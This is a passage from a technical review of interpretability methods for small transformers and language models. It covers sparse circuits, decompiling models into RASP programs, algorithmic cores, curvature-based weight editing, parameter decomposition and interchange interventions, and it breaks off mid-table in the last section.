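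A second circuit uses a heuristic to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. The average is a poor substitute for a count because it also depends on the number of tokens. If the context contained only the list, two opening brackets among ten tokens would give the same average as one among five. The averaging head gives nearly equal weight to every position, so moderate sharpening would barely affect it.

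Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict where the full model would fail. Very long nested lists diluted the average, so the model closed them with one bracket instead of two. Unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list made the model close the list with two brackets instead of one. Very long nested lists also misled dense models of similar ability, which suggests but doesn't prove that those models rely on a similar average.

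Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable. As a possible workaround, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. Changing the sparse model's signal for quote type also changed which quote the dense model predicted, though they call these results preliminary.

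*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of the dense models in the comparison. But a circuit for one task uses only some of its components' connections. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, so closing lists may be a small part of what they do.

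A small circuit may also solve the task differently from the full model, because the search selects circuits that give good answers, whether or not they use the model's method. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a forum post that replicates the main results, presents evidence that this happens. The same post finds that replacing components with zeros usually gives much smaller circuits than replacing them with averages, so circuit size depends partly on how components are removed. Gao and colleagues showed that deleting their circuits severely harms performance, but they accept that replacing components with averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. The bracket circuit has stronger support, because the full model made the errors predicted from the circuit.

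## Translating a trained transformer into a program

An ordinary transformer has none of these restrictions, and all its blocks write to one shared stream. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by rewriting the trained model as an equivalent program, then deleting and simplifying lines as long as the program still gives the model's answers. If only a few readable lines remain, a reader can check whether they describe a correct procedure.

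The method builds on RASP, a programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. RASP's operations mirror those of a transformer, so a RASP program describes something a transformer could compute, though a trained model may do the same task differently. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), Weiss and colleagues compared the attention in their hand-written programs with that of models trained on the same tasks. The similarity varied and was only partial for string reversal. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) worked on recovering programs from weights produced by the compiler Tracr. Huang and colleagues believe their method is the first to recover RASP code from normally trained models.

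### The language

Their dialect, Decompiled RASP or D-RASP, starts from two variables. One, `token`, records which symbol stands at each position, and the other, `pos`, records the position itself. Both use lists with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so with the alphabet a, b, c the symbol b is (0, 1, 0). Programs build everything else with four operations:

| Operation | What it does | Counterpart in the transformer |
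|---|---|---|
| `select` | scores each pair of positions | queries and keys |
| `aggregate` | turns scores into weights and averages a variable under them | what a head copies |
| `element_wise_op` | applies a function at each position separately | feed-forward block |
| `project` | converts a variable into a score for each output symbol | final output matrix |

A selector multiplies a variable $q$ at position $i$, a matrix $A$, and a variable $k$ at position $s$. An aggregation adds up one or more selectors and averages a variable $w$:

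$$\alpha(i,s)=q(i)^{\top}A\,k(s),\qquad v(i)=\sum_{s\le i}\frac{e^{\alpha(i,s)}}{\sum_{s'\le i}e^{\alpha(i,s')}}\;w(s)$$

The sums stop at $i$ because these models cannot attend to later positions. The weights come from a softmax, as in a real transformer, whereas older RASP dialects use simpler rules that can't reproduce a trained head exactly.

### From one attention head to four selectors

Before the first layer, the stream at position $i$ is $Et_i+Pp_i$, where $t_i$ and $p_i$ are the values of `token` and `pos`, and the matrices $E$ and $P$ hold the learned embeddings. With $Q$ and $K$ for a head's query and key matrices, the attention score of positions $i$ and $s$ multiplies out into four terms:

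$$t_i^{\top}(E^{\top}Q^{\top}KE)\,t_s+t_i^{\top}(E^{\top}Q^{\top}KP)\,p_s+p_i^{\top}(P^{\top}Q^{\top}KE)\,t_s+p_i^{\top}(P^{\top}Q^{\top}KP)\,p_s$$

Each term is one selector, and the matrix in brackets is its $A$. The first selector compares symbols with symbols, the last compares positions with positions, and the middle two compare symbols with positions. The rows and columns of these matrices stand for symbols or positions, so a person can read them. In the first matrix, the entry in row b and column c is how strongly a position holding b attends to one holding c. A head that always attends to the previous position would have large entries just below the diagonal of the last matrix.

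The entries of these matrices do not depend on how the space is rotated, unlike the entries of the stream. A rotation changes $E$, $P$, $Q$ and $K$ but not the four products.

The head then averages `token` and `pos` using its weights, which gives two new variables. For a model with one layer and one head, the translation has 13 lines: four selectors, two aggregations, one line for the feed-forward block, five projections and a final line that adds up the scores. In a deeper model, the next layer treats every variable so far as a separate input. Huang and colleagues note that this resembles architectures that append outputs to the stream. Their translation gives a similar separation without changing how the model trains.

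### Why normalisation has to be linear

GPT-2, the 2019 language model whose design these models follow, normalises the stream before each block. It subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The division prevents the split into variables, because the standard deviation depends on all the contributions together. For example, if two contributions are (3, −3) and (1, −1), normalising each separately and adding the results gives (2, −2), but normalising their sum, (4, −4), gives (1, −1). If the model always divided by 2 instead, both methods would give (2, −2).

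Huang and colleagues therefore assume that replacing the standard deviation with a constant has a negligible effect on the model's answers. Under this linear layer norm assumption, they prove that every GPT-2-style transformer has an exactly equivalent D-RASP program. They cite earlier work in which language models lost little performance without division by the standard deviation, but the researchers fine-tuned those models after removing it. Huang and colleagues keep the trained weights and fit only the constants at this step, so the replacement has to work without fine-tuning.

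### Why the first program is so long

Every attention head makes a new copy of every variable it receives, so the number of variables multiplies with each layer. With four heads, the two initial variables become ten. The method also tries to split each feed-forward block into separate functions of one variable each, which doubles the number to 20. The next three layers each multiply it by ten, to 200, 2,000 and 20,000. The number of selectors grows faster because they pair variables with each other. The fourth layer receives 2,000 variables, so each of its four heads needs $2{,}000^2$ selectors, for a total of 16 million.

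The paper reports program lengths for two models trained to find the most frequent letter in a string. The direct translation has 56 lines for the model with one layer of four heads and 16,201,616 lines for the model with four such layers. After pruning, both models gave the same three-line program, which computes each letter's share of the string so far and outputs the letter with the largest share.

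### Pruning with trained gates

To decide which lines to keep, the method gives each connection in the model a gate, a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1 that represents the probability of keeping it. Closing a gate replaces whatever the connection carries with a constant vector, the same for every input and every position. Training adjusts the gates and the constants together to minimise

$$D_{KL}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{pruned})+\lambda\sum\theta$$

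The first term measures how much the pruned model's output probabilities differ from the original's, and the second penalises open gates. Learning the constants avoids the usual objection to ablation with zeros. If the model's answers stay the same when the best available constant replaces a connection, the model does not need the information in that connection.

The method prunes in stages, so it never writes out all 16 million lines. It first removes whole connections between components, such as everything one head sends to another, along with every path that runs through them. It then expands what is left into separate paths and prunes those, and finally prunes individual selectors. Repeating this with different values of $\lambda$ gives a range of programs, from long and faithful to short and unfaithful.

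Huang and colleagues accept the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90%, meaning that the program and the original model make the same prediction at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs. This is strict for long outputs, because a program that agreed with the model on 99.9% of single predictions, independently of one another, would match on only about 90% of outputs with 100 symbols. But match accuracy is measured on random samples, so the inputs on which they disagree could share a feature that a different test would reveal. It also compares the program with the model rather than with the correct answer, so a faithful translation of a heuristic would pass.

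### Replacing learned matrices with simple ones

A pruned program can still contain large tables of learned numbers. The method tries to replace each one with a primitive from a small library. For selectors, the library includes "the same symbol", "the previous position", "every third position" and "no preference". For feed-forward blocks, it includes leaving a variable unchanged and keeping only its largest entry. If no primitive fits, the method simplifies the matrix by moving its entries towards small whole numbers, or shows sample inputs to a feed-forward function beside the outputs they make more likely.

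In the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of the selectors, 30% of the projections and 19% of the feed-forward operations. A person has to interpret the rest. Splitting a feed-forward block also requires training small new networks to reproduce its effect, so that part of a program matches the model's outputs but doesn't use its neurons.

These replacements can lower accuracy because the cut-offs for matrices are set relative to the pruned program's match rather than fixed at 90%. Two published programs fell below the paper's own 90% standard, one for counting from one number to another (from 94% to 86%) and one for three interleaved majority votes (from 92% to 80%). For both tasks, a model with a different architecture yielded a program that stayed above 90%.

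### A recovered program for nested brackets

The bracket task in this example allows at most four levels of nesting. At each step the model has to name every symbol that could legally come next, which may include an end marker. Huang and colleagues chose this format because, in preliminary trials, models trained to tell valid strings from invalid ones learned shortcuts, on bracket strings among others. The model has one layer with two heads, and the direct translation would have 32 lines. The recovered program has four:

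```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1    = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The first line has no selector, so every position so far gets equal weight, and `a1` holds the share of each symbol among those read, including a marker at the start of the string. The second line turns the shares into a score for each possible next symbol. The third passes the scores on unchanged, and the fourth converts each into a separate yes or no. For the string (((()))), the program does the following:

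| Read so far | Share of start marker | Share of ( | Share of ) | ( allowed | ) allowed | End allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | no | yes |
| ( | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | yes | yes | no |
| (((( | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | no | yes | no |
| (((() | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 | yes | yes | no |
| (((()))) | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | yes | no | yes |

The second line allows an opening bracket if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the start marker's share. It allows a closing bracket if there are more opening than closing brackets so far, and allows the string to end if the numbers are equal. This rule is correct for strings of any length because multiplying the shares by the number of symbols read turns them into counts, and the start marker's count is always 1. The three conditions therefore check whether the depth is below four, above zero,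 or exactly zero.

The circuit that Gao and colleagues found for closing Python lists also averages over opening brackets, and it made errors on long lists because the average shrank. In this program, the start marker's share shrinks at the same rate, so the program's comparison still works. Averaging over all positions is therefore part of a heuristic in their model and part of an algorithm in this one.

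The claim that the program is exact depends on its second line, a learned function that no primitive could replace. Huang and colleagues inferred the rule from the function's outputs on sample inputs. After 149 symbols, one unmatched bracket changes the shares by less than 1%, so a learned function could plausibly misclassify long strings even if the rule describes it well. The original model was right on all sampled strings of up to 100 symbols and on 98.3% of those with 101 to 150. The final program matched the model on 99% of samples.

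Other recovered programs also contain a single recognisable procedure. A model that copies strings without repeated symbols uses an induction head, as did one of Friedman and colleagues' programs. Their sorting program added up guesses, but Huang and colleagues' sorting model attends from the number it has just output to slightly larger numbers in the list, most strongly to the smallest of them, which it outputs next. The final program recovered from this model matches it on only 90% of inputs.

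A program with few lines can still have a long description, because one line can contain any function. The program for strings with an even number of a's has five lines, one of which computes whether the distance between the current position and the start marker is even. The learned function in that line could be a table covering the roughly 150 positions the model handles, and the program would still have five lines.

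### Which models yielded programs

Huang and colleagues trained models with one, two or four layers on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Training inputs had at most 50 symbols, and the tests went up to 150. Earlier theory had linked short RASP programs to success on longer inputs, so they expected to decompile only the models that generalised in length. Counting a model as generalising if it scored at least 90% on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols, their main results are:

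| | Models that generalise | Models that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 13 of 13 decompiled | 0 of 18 decompiled |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 decompiled | 0 of 3 decompiled |

The contrast is large, but the models are not independent. Ten of the 18 failures on algorithmic tasks come from snapshots of only two training runs, taken before the model had fully learned the task.

A second experiment gives a less tidy picture. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks with a generalising model, Huang and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random seed. Of these 80 models, 56 generalised and 56 yielded programs, but they were not the same 56:

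| Task | Generalised | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter, majority of bits, sorting | 10 of 10 each | 10 of 10 each |
| Copying without repeated symbols | 7 | 7 |
| Copying without repeated pairs | 10 | 7 |
| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majority votes | 0 | 2 |

At least three models therefore yielded a program without generalising, and at least three others generalised but could not be turned into a program. Bakalova (2026), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, states without qualification that models that do not generalise to longer inputs cannot be decompiled. The seed experiment contradicts this, though the exceptions may have fallen just short of the 90% threshold. The main model for the interleaved votes, which has the same settings, passed it narrowly with 91.7%.

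The seed experiment also provides good evidence that the programs are not accidents of the search. The ten models for the most-frequent-letter task had seven different sets of connections after pruning, and all seven reduced to the same program. Copying without repeated pairs is an exception. At training step 3,300, one model found its place in the string by adding two comparisons, one for each symbol of a pair. By the end of training, it combined three neighbouring symbols into a single variable and compared those. Its accuracy had hardly changed, so testing its answers would not have revealed the switch.

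### What a failed search means

A short program that reproduces a model's answers at many lengths is strong evidence that the model runs the procedure the program describes. Ablation supports the choice of parts, and a reader can check the program's logic for untested lengths. Failure to find such a program is much harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues regard it as a finding about models that rely on heuristics, but acknowledge that the method can miss a short program that exists.

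In the main results, all 26 failures happened when constants replaced the standard deviations, after which no version of the model matched the original on 90% of inputs. Each failure shows only that normalisation mattered to the model's answers. Huang and colleagues therefore also pruned these models with normalisation left in place, and most still needed a large share of their connections. This suggests that the models' computations really are more tangled, although a dense set of connections does not rule out a short description.

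On the formal languages, the method recovered programs for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 levels but not 3, even though the 3-level model was right on every test sample. A short program for three levels exists, since changing the four in the rule above to a three gives one. The model may compute that rule in a way that depends on normalisation, or it may do something else, and the failure doesn't show which. Huang and colleagues call such cases uncommon, but these cases make up five of the 14 formal-language models that generalised.

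One of the five failures may correctly indicate that the model has not fully learned the language. In that language, only 2s may follow the last 0, and the theory behind the method predicts that no program in a closely related RASP dialect can express it. The model still scored 100% on longer samples, but Huang and colleagues suggest that their samples may have been too easy, since earlier work with harder tests found that transformers struggle with this language.

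Whether decompilation fails can also depend on the range of input lengths tested. Six models were almost perfect up to length 50 but failed on much longer strings. When Huang and colleagues required the program to match the model only up to length 50, three of the six could be decompiled, while the other three still had a match accuracy close to zero. So some models that fail on long inputs have a compact procedure for short ones. The standard test misses this procedure because the program must also reproduce the model's errors on long inputs.

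The remaining sources of failure, the library and the search, are easier to assess. A gap in the library makes a program harder to read, but Huang and colleagues still count the decompilation as a success. The search could in principle settle on a poor set of gates, but for 17 of 21 decompiled models, every successful run gave the published set of connections, a subset of it, or a superset of it. This shows that the search is stable where it succeeds, but we can infer little from it about the models on which the search failed.

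All of this evidence comes from small models, each trained on one task, with a learned vector for every position. By the formula for program length, even the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would translate into more than $10^{26}$ lines before pruning. Pruning in stages avoids writing out all these lines, but nobody has shown that it works at that scale. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could reduce to a short program, because its training data are so varied. They consider short programs for individual tasks more plausible, because language models are known to contain induction heads like those in the copying program. They leave the search for such programs to future work.

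## Splitting the weights or activations of an ordinary trained model

Unlike decompilation, some methods for splitting up a trained transformer already work on language models, and they need neither a program nor a special architecture. Algorithmic core extraction looks for the few activation directions a task depends on. Curvature-based separation sorts directions in the weights by how much the model's performance across the training data depends on them. Parameter decomposition breaks the weights into thousands of small pieces, only a few of which should matter for any one input. None of these methods checks whether the part it finds gives the right answer on every input, so each can isolate a heuristic as easily as an algorithm.

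### Algorithmic cores

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks for directions that are both active and relevant, meaning that the activations vary along them and the model's answer responds to them. The method starts from the activations at one layer for many inputs. It subtracts their average and stores them as the rows of a matrix $H$. A second matrix, $J$, records how much each of the task's output scores would change with a small change in each entry of the activations. A singular value decomposition then ranks the patterns in the product of the two by strength:

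$$HJ^{\top}=U\Sigma V^{\top},\qquad \text{core}=\text{span}(H^{\top}U_r)$$

Here $U_r$ holds the $r$ strongest patterns, and multiplying by $H^{\top}$ turns them back into directions in the activations. If $P$ is the projection onto the core, an activation $h$ splits into $Ph$ and $h-Ph$. The core is sufficient if the model still does the task with only $Ph$, and necessary if performance drops to about chance with only $h-Ph$.

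| Task | Models | Core size | Intact | Core only | Core removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain with four symbols | 3 with one layer | 3 of 64 dimensions | 74.8% | 74.8% | 24–26% |
| Addition modulo 53 | 3 with two layers | 10 of 128 for sufficiency, 18 for necessity | about 100% | within 0.1 points of intact | under 4% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 6 language models | 1 of 768 to 5,120 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.92–1.00 | 0.10–0.24 |
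| Indirect object | the same 6 | 16–143, over two positions | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.53–0.69 |

The scores for the two language tasks measure the probability that the model ranks two prompts with opposite answers in the right order, rather than accuracy, so 0.5 is chance.

In a Markov chain, the next symbol depends only on the current one. In Schiffman's chain, the current symbol repeats with probability 0.75 and otherwise changes to the next of four symbols in a ring, so no model can be right more than 75% of the time. Schiffman fitted an operator that predicts a core's next state from its current one. The operator's eigenvalues, which describe how it shrinks and rotates states, closely matched the chain's. This is weaker evidence about the model than it may seem, because the test sequences themselves follow the chain. Any representation that puts the four symbols at the corners of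 a tetrahedron would give the same eigenvalues, however the model used it.

For modular addition, no core passed the tests until the models grokked at around epoch 800. If weight decay stayed on, the cores then grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, although the number of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed. Schiffman explains this growth by the penalty on squared weights. A total weight of 1 on a single frequency has a penalty of 1, but the same total spread evenly over four frequencies has a penalty of only $4\times0.25^2=0.25$. Weight decay therefore favours copies of the same calculation at more and more frequencies, so a large core doesn't necessarily mean a complicated procedure. Schiffman also recovered a rotation among the answers without assuming one. But the fit used averages over all inputs with the same answer, and these averages would probably look alike for the clock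 and pizza algorithms.

The agreement prompts resemble "The key to the cabinets", where the second noun always differs in number from the subject. In language models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters, a single axis near the end of the model passed both tests. Reflecting the activations along this axis reversed the models' choice of verb. For "The key next to the cabinets", it lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. When the models generated longer text, the same intervention also affected verbs that Schiffman had not used to find the axis, such as "has" and "have".

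The indirect object task shows why necessity and sufficiency need separate tests. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". A core of 7 to 21 dimensions at the last word was sufficient in all six models, but removing it still left scores of 0.80 to 1.00, so the models evidently had other ways to reach the answer. Schiffman also had to remove a second core, at the repeated name, to bring performance close to chance. The scores in the table come from sentence patterns and names not used to find these cores.

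Both tests apply to the subspace as a whole. Schiffman points out that a core can pass both even if some of its dimensions are unnecessary or the rest of the activations contain information about the task. The altered activations may also be unlike any the model normally produces.

A core can also blend the signals of an algorithm and a heuristic if they agree on nearly all the inputs in $H$. A small example shows how. Suppose the activations have three entries and the output is the sum of the second and third. On the inputs used to find the core, the third entry is always zero and the first is always twice the second. The core is then the direction (2, 1, 0), and it passes both tests perfectly, although the output never uses the first entry. On a new input with activations (2, −1, 0), the model outputs −1. Keeping only the core changes the activations to (1.2, 0.6, 0) and the output to 0.6.

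The agreement results could involve a blend of this kind. The model scored better with only the core kept than it did intact, and far below chance with the core removed. This may be because the remaining activations favour the number of the wrong noun, but an axis that tilts towards unused, correlated entries could also produce both effects by itself.

### Sorting weights by curvature

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025) splits weights rather than activations, using curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values in a given direction. For a single memorised passage, curvature is high in the directions that store it, because a small change stops the model from reciting the passage. But different passages use different directions, so the loss is nearly flat in each of these directions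 when averaged over the data. A mechanism that many inputs share has moderate curvature on all of them, so that curvature remains after averaging.

For example, suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one passage in 1,000 and zero for the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 for every passage. Their averages are 0.1 and 1, so the direction that stores the single passage looks flatter.

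To estimate average curvature, Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix $W$, it requires the correlations among the activations entering the matrix and among the loss gradients at its output. The eigenvectors $v_j$ of the first table and $u_i$ of the second provide a new set of directions, in which the matrix is an exact sum:

$$W=\sum_{i,j}(u_i^{\top}Wv_j)\,u_iv_j^{\top}$$

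The estimated curvature of each term is the product of the two eigenvalues. Merullo and colleagues kept the terms with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this to two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2, an open language model with seven billion parameters. Different abilities suffered to very different degrees:

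| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The edit reduced the share of a set of memorised training passages that the model completed word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous quotations, the share fell to 16.1%. The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely options for the next token) from 19.0 to 22.8.

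In one arithmetic problem, the edited model reproduced the original's reasoning exactly but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. However, its score on a set of logical expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

Results from a simpler edit cast some doubt on how much of this depends on curvature. Merullo and colleagues also tried deleting the smallest singular values of the weight matrices, which requires no data. In the seven-billion-parameter model, this reduced recitation to 3.0% for the training passages and 17.5% for the quotations, with slightly less damage to ordinary text. The curvature method had a clearer advantage in a smaller model, which still recited 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the simpler one.

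The best evidence for the link to memorisation comes from an image classifier. Merullo and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of its training images, and it could learn those labels only by memorising them. After the edit, the share of these images to which the classifier gave the random label fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the share to which it gave the true label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%.

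The kept and deleted terms add up to the original matrix, and they are ordered by estimated average curvature on the chosen data. Calling the deleted terms "memorisation" is an interpretation. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the flat directions could instead contain precise, sophisticated mechanisms that few inputs use. They also acknowledge that they can only speculate about why arithmetic depends on these directions.

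### A heuristic can be general

The order in the last table, from recitation to logical reasoning, may look like a scale from heuristics to algorithms. But memorisation and generality concern how many inputs share a computation, while the difference between a heuristic and an algorithm is whether the computation is right on every input. Two-digit addition provides an example of each combination:

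| | Right on every input | Not right on every input |
|---|---|---|
| A separate answer for each input | a table of all 8,100 sums | the stored answers to one worksheet |
| One rule for all inputs | column addition | adding columns without the carry |

Subject–verb agreement also has a general heuristic: match the verb to the nearest preceding noun. This rule applies to every sentence without storing any. It only needs to track singular or plural, which a single axis can represent. It is right for "The keys are" but produces "The key to the cabinets are". If a model used this rule, a researcher searching for a core using only one-noun prompts would find one that was one-dimensional, necessary and sufficient. Schiffman's prompts avoid this problem by including a second noun that differs in number from the subject, and the models mostly chose the verb that matched the subject.

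The degree heuristic for connectivity is general too. If a model used it for every graph, the weights behind it would probably have high average curvature, so an edit like Merullo and colleagues' would keep them. The same edit could delete the weights an adder uses to pass a carry through four columns, because those weights might matter on very few inputs. The edit could therefore remove part of an algorithm and leave a heuristic.

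### Breaking the weights into small pieces

Averaging over the data hides which inputs use which weights. Parameter decomposition instead tries to identify which parts of the weights the model needs for each input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an attribution-based version, which trains components to add up to the original network and selects those with the highest estimated effect on each example (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025). Each component is as large as the whole network, which makes the method computationally demanding. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced it with a less demanding method that was also less sensitive to its settings and better at recovering the known mechanisms of toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the stochastic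 method to a complete language model.

Both of the later methods split each weight matrix into pieces of rank one:

$$W=\Delta+\sum_c u_cv_c^{\top}$$

Each piece reads the activations along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ contains whatever the pieces miss. A second network estimates how important each piece is at each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. If $g_c$ is 0, multiplying that piece by any number from 0 to 1 should not change the model's output. If $g_c$ is 1, the piece has to stay as it is.

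The 2026 version trains the pieces and the importance estimates to minimise a weighted sum of five terms:

$$\beta_1L_{\text{adversarial}}+\beta_2L_{\text{random}}+\beta_3L_{\text{importance}}+\beta_4L_{\text{frequency}}+\beta_5L_{\text{remainder}}$$

The first two terms measure how far the output moves when the permitted multipliers are chosen to move it the most or drawn at random. The third penalises the total importance of the pieces, so that only a few matter for each input. The fourth penalises pieces that matter for many inputs, and the last keeps $\Delta$ small.

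The adversarial term matters when pieces cancel each other out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an answer's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only tested removing all the unimportant pieces at once could label both unimportant. The adversary can remove just one, which shifts the score by 5, so both have to count as important.

A toy model with known parts shows the effect of the frequency term. The model has 64 rank-one circuits in layers 21 neurons wide, and only one circuit is active at a time. The circuits come in groups of eight, and those in a group all start from the same neurons or all end at the same ones. If two circuits write in the same direction $u$, their sum is $uv_1^{\top}+uv_2^{\top}=u(v_1+v_2)^{\top}$, which still has rank one. A decomposition could therefore merge eight circuits into one piece.

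The importance term does not penalize this merger, because with one input per circuit, eight separate pieces and one merged piece both have a total importance of 8. The frequency term multiplies each piece's total importance $s$ by $\log_2(1+s)$, which gives 8 for the separate pieces but $8\log_2 9\approx25$ for the merged one. Bushnaq and colleagues use this model as a theoretical argument. In their language model, they saw signs that some pieces still combined two unrelated computations.

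That language model has four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition covers the roughly 28 million parameters outside the embeddings. It uses about 10,000 pieces, and an average token needs 205 of them. When the researchers allowed eight times as many pieces, the number in use hardly changed, which suggests that it depends on the model and not just the settings.

Reconstruction is much less exact than these figures might suggest. The original model has a loss of 2.71. The loss is 2.72 with all the pieces but without $\Delta$, 2.84 with random multipliers, and between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the important pieces. The original model had already reached that last range after 8–12% of its training.

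The decomposition also withstands only a weak adversary. The output's divergence from the original was 0.83 when the adversary had 20 steps to find damaging multipliers, and 25 when it had 160 steps, by which point the output no longer resembled the original. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but it remains unclear how much robustness is enough.

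The decomposition guarantees only that the pieces and $\Delta$ add up to the original weights and that each piece has rank one. Training encourages the other properties but does not guarantee them. The researchers infer what a piece does from the text on which it matters.

In one case study, the model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.55 after the prompt "< u , v". A search that removed all unimportant pieces together found a circuit of 14 pieces that made the same prediction, but this circuit failed completely once an adversary could partly restore the other pieces. For the closely related prediction after "u", a search that allowed for such an adversary kept 162 pieces. Some pieces in the circuits found by this stricter search carry information about the opening bracket to later tokens. An algorithm for matching brackets and a heuristic that looks for any recent opening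 bracket could both need such pieces, and which one the model uses cannot be determined from this prompt because it contains only one bracket.

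## Testing whether a channel does the work

As the toy adder showed, a probe can read a quantity that the model never uses. When a vector of several hundred numbers mixes its inputs non-linearly, a linear probe can read many functions of those inputs from it, including some the model never needed to compute. To show that the model uses a quantity, we have to change that quantity and see whether the output changes.

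### Four tests on one task

The digit task in *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) has a formula that predicts what each test should find. The model receives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a position $D$, and has to give the digit at that position when $N$ is written in base $B$. Positions count from zero at the right. The answer is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D}\right\rfloor \bmod B$$

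For $N=347$, $B=10$ and $D=1$, the power $B^D$ is 10. Dividing 347 by 10 and rounding down gives 34, and dividing 34 by 10 leaves a remainder of 4, the middle digit of 347. A model might follow the formula step by step, computing the power, then the quotient, then the remainder.

A probe that reads the quotient 34 from some activation is the weakest evidence for this hypothesis. Ablating the activation is a stronger test, but the activation may also contain $D$, and ablation removes both, so the test does not show which information the model used. Patching can narrow this down when the donor, the input that supplies the new activation, differs from the original input in only one respect.

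The strongest of the four tests is a swap, or interchange intervention. It copies only the part of the activation that supposedly holds one intermediate value and leaves the rest alone. The researcher makes the same swap in the hypothesised algorithm, which then predicts an exact answer. Suppose the donor input is $N=600$, $B=7$ and $D=2$. Its power is 49, its quotient is 12, and its answer is 5. The prediction for the original input depends on which value the swap transfers:

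| Value taken from the donor | Rest of the calculation | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 347 ÷ 10 → 34, remainder by 10 | 4 |
| Position, $D=2$ | 347 ÷ 100 → 3, remainder by 10 | 3 |
| Power, $B^D=49$ | 347 ÷ 49 → 7, remainder by 10 | 7 |
| Quotient, 12 | remainder by 10 | 2 |
| Finished digit, 5 | none | 5 |

If swapping the supposed quotient makes the model answer 2, general disruption is unlikely to be the cause, because 2 is the wrong answer to both questions. Researchers repeat the swap over many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

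### Intermediates that the output does not read

Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers on numbers from 0 to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. For each model, the test paired 100 numbers with five bases. The training data included these numbers and bases, but never in the same pairs. The models answered 99.83% of the test questions correctly on average.

The probes seemed to confirm the formula. At the position of the token for $D$, a linear probe explained 100% of the variance in $B^D$ after the first layer and 96% of the variance in the quotient two layers later. The answer digit was clearest near the end of the model, at the position that produces it, where a probe explained 94% of its variance. A linear model using only the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$ explained just 25% of the variance in $B^D$, 50% in the quotient and 33% in the answer digit.

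But probes on the same networks before training also did well on the intermediate quantities, in some cases nearly as well as after training. Training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect score for the power, but at most 33% for the quotient. The power was also easy to fit because the data contained at most ten bases, and so only a few dozen combinations of $B$ and $D$. Largely the same combinations appeared in the examples used to fit the probe and those used to score it.

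The researchers then blocked the output positions from attending to the token for $D$ in selected layers, numbered 0 to 9:

| Layers blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% |
| 0–1 | 73.1% |
| 0–2 | 55.9% |
| 4–9 | 99.8% |
| 2–9 | 91.0% |
| 1–9 | 35.1% |
| 0–9 | 32.1% |

Some loss was unavoidable because $D$ appears nowhere else in the prompt, so the output positions have no other way to get it. Most of the loss comes from blocking layer 1, which reads the state that layer 0 has just produced, while blocking layers 4 to 9 does almost no harm. This makes it less likely that the output depends on a quotient refined in later layers. The output could still use the quotient from the earliest layers, where probes could already read it quite well.

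Patching settled the matter for this route. In every layer, Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values that the output positions read from the token for $D$ with those from a donor run. Each donor had a different answer and differed from the original input in one field:

| Donor differs in | Model keeps its original answer | Model gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
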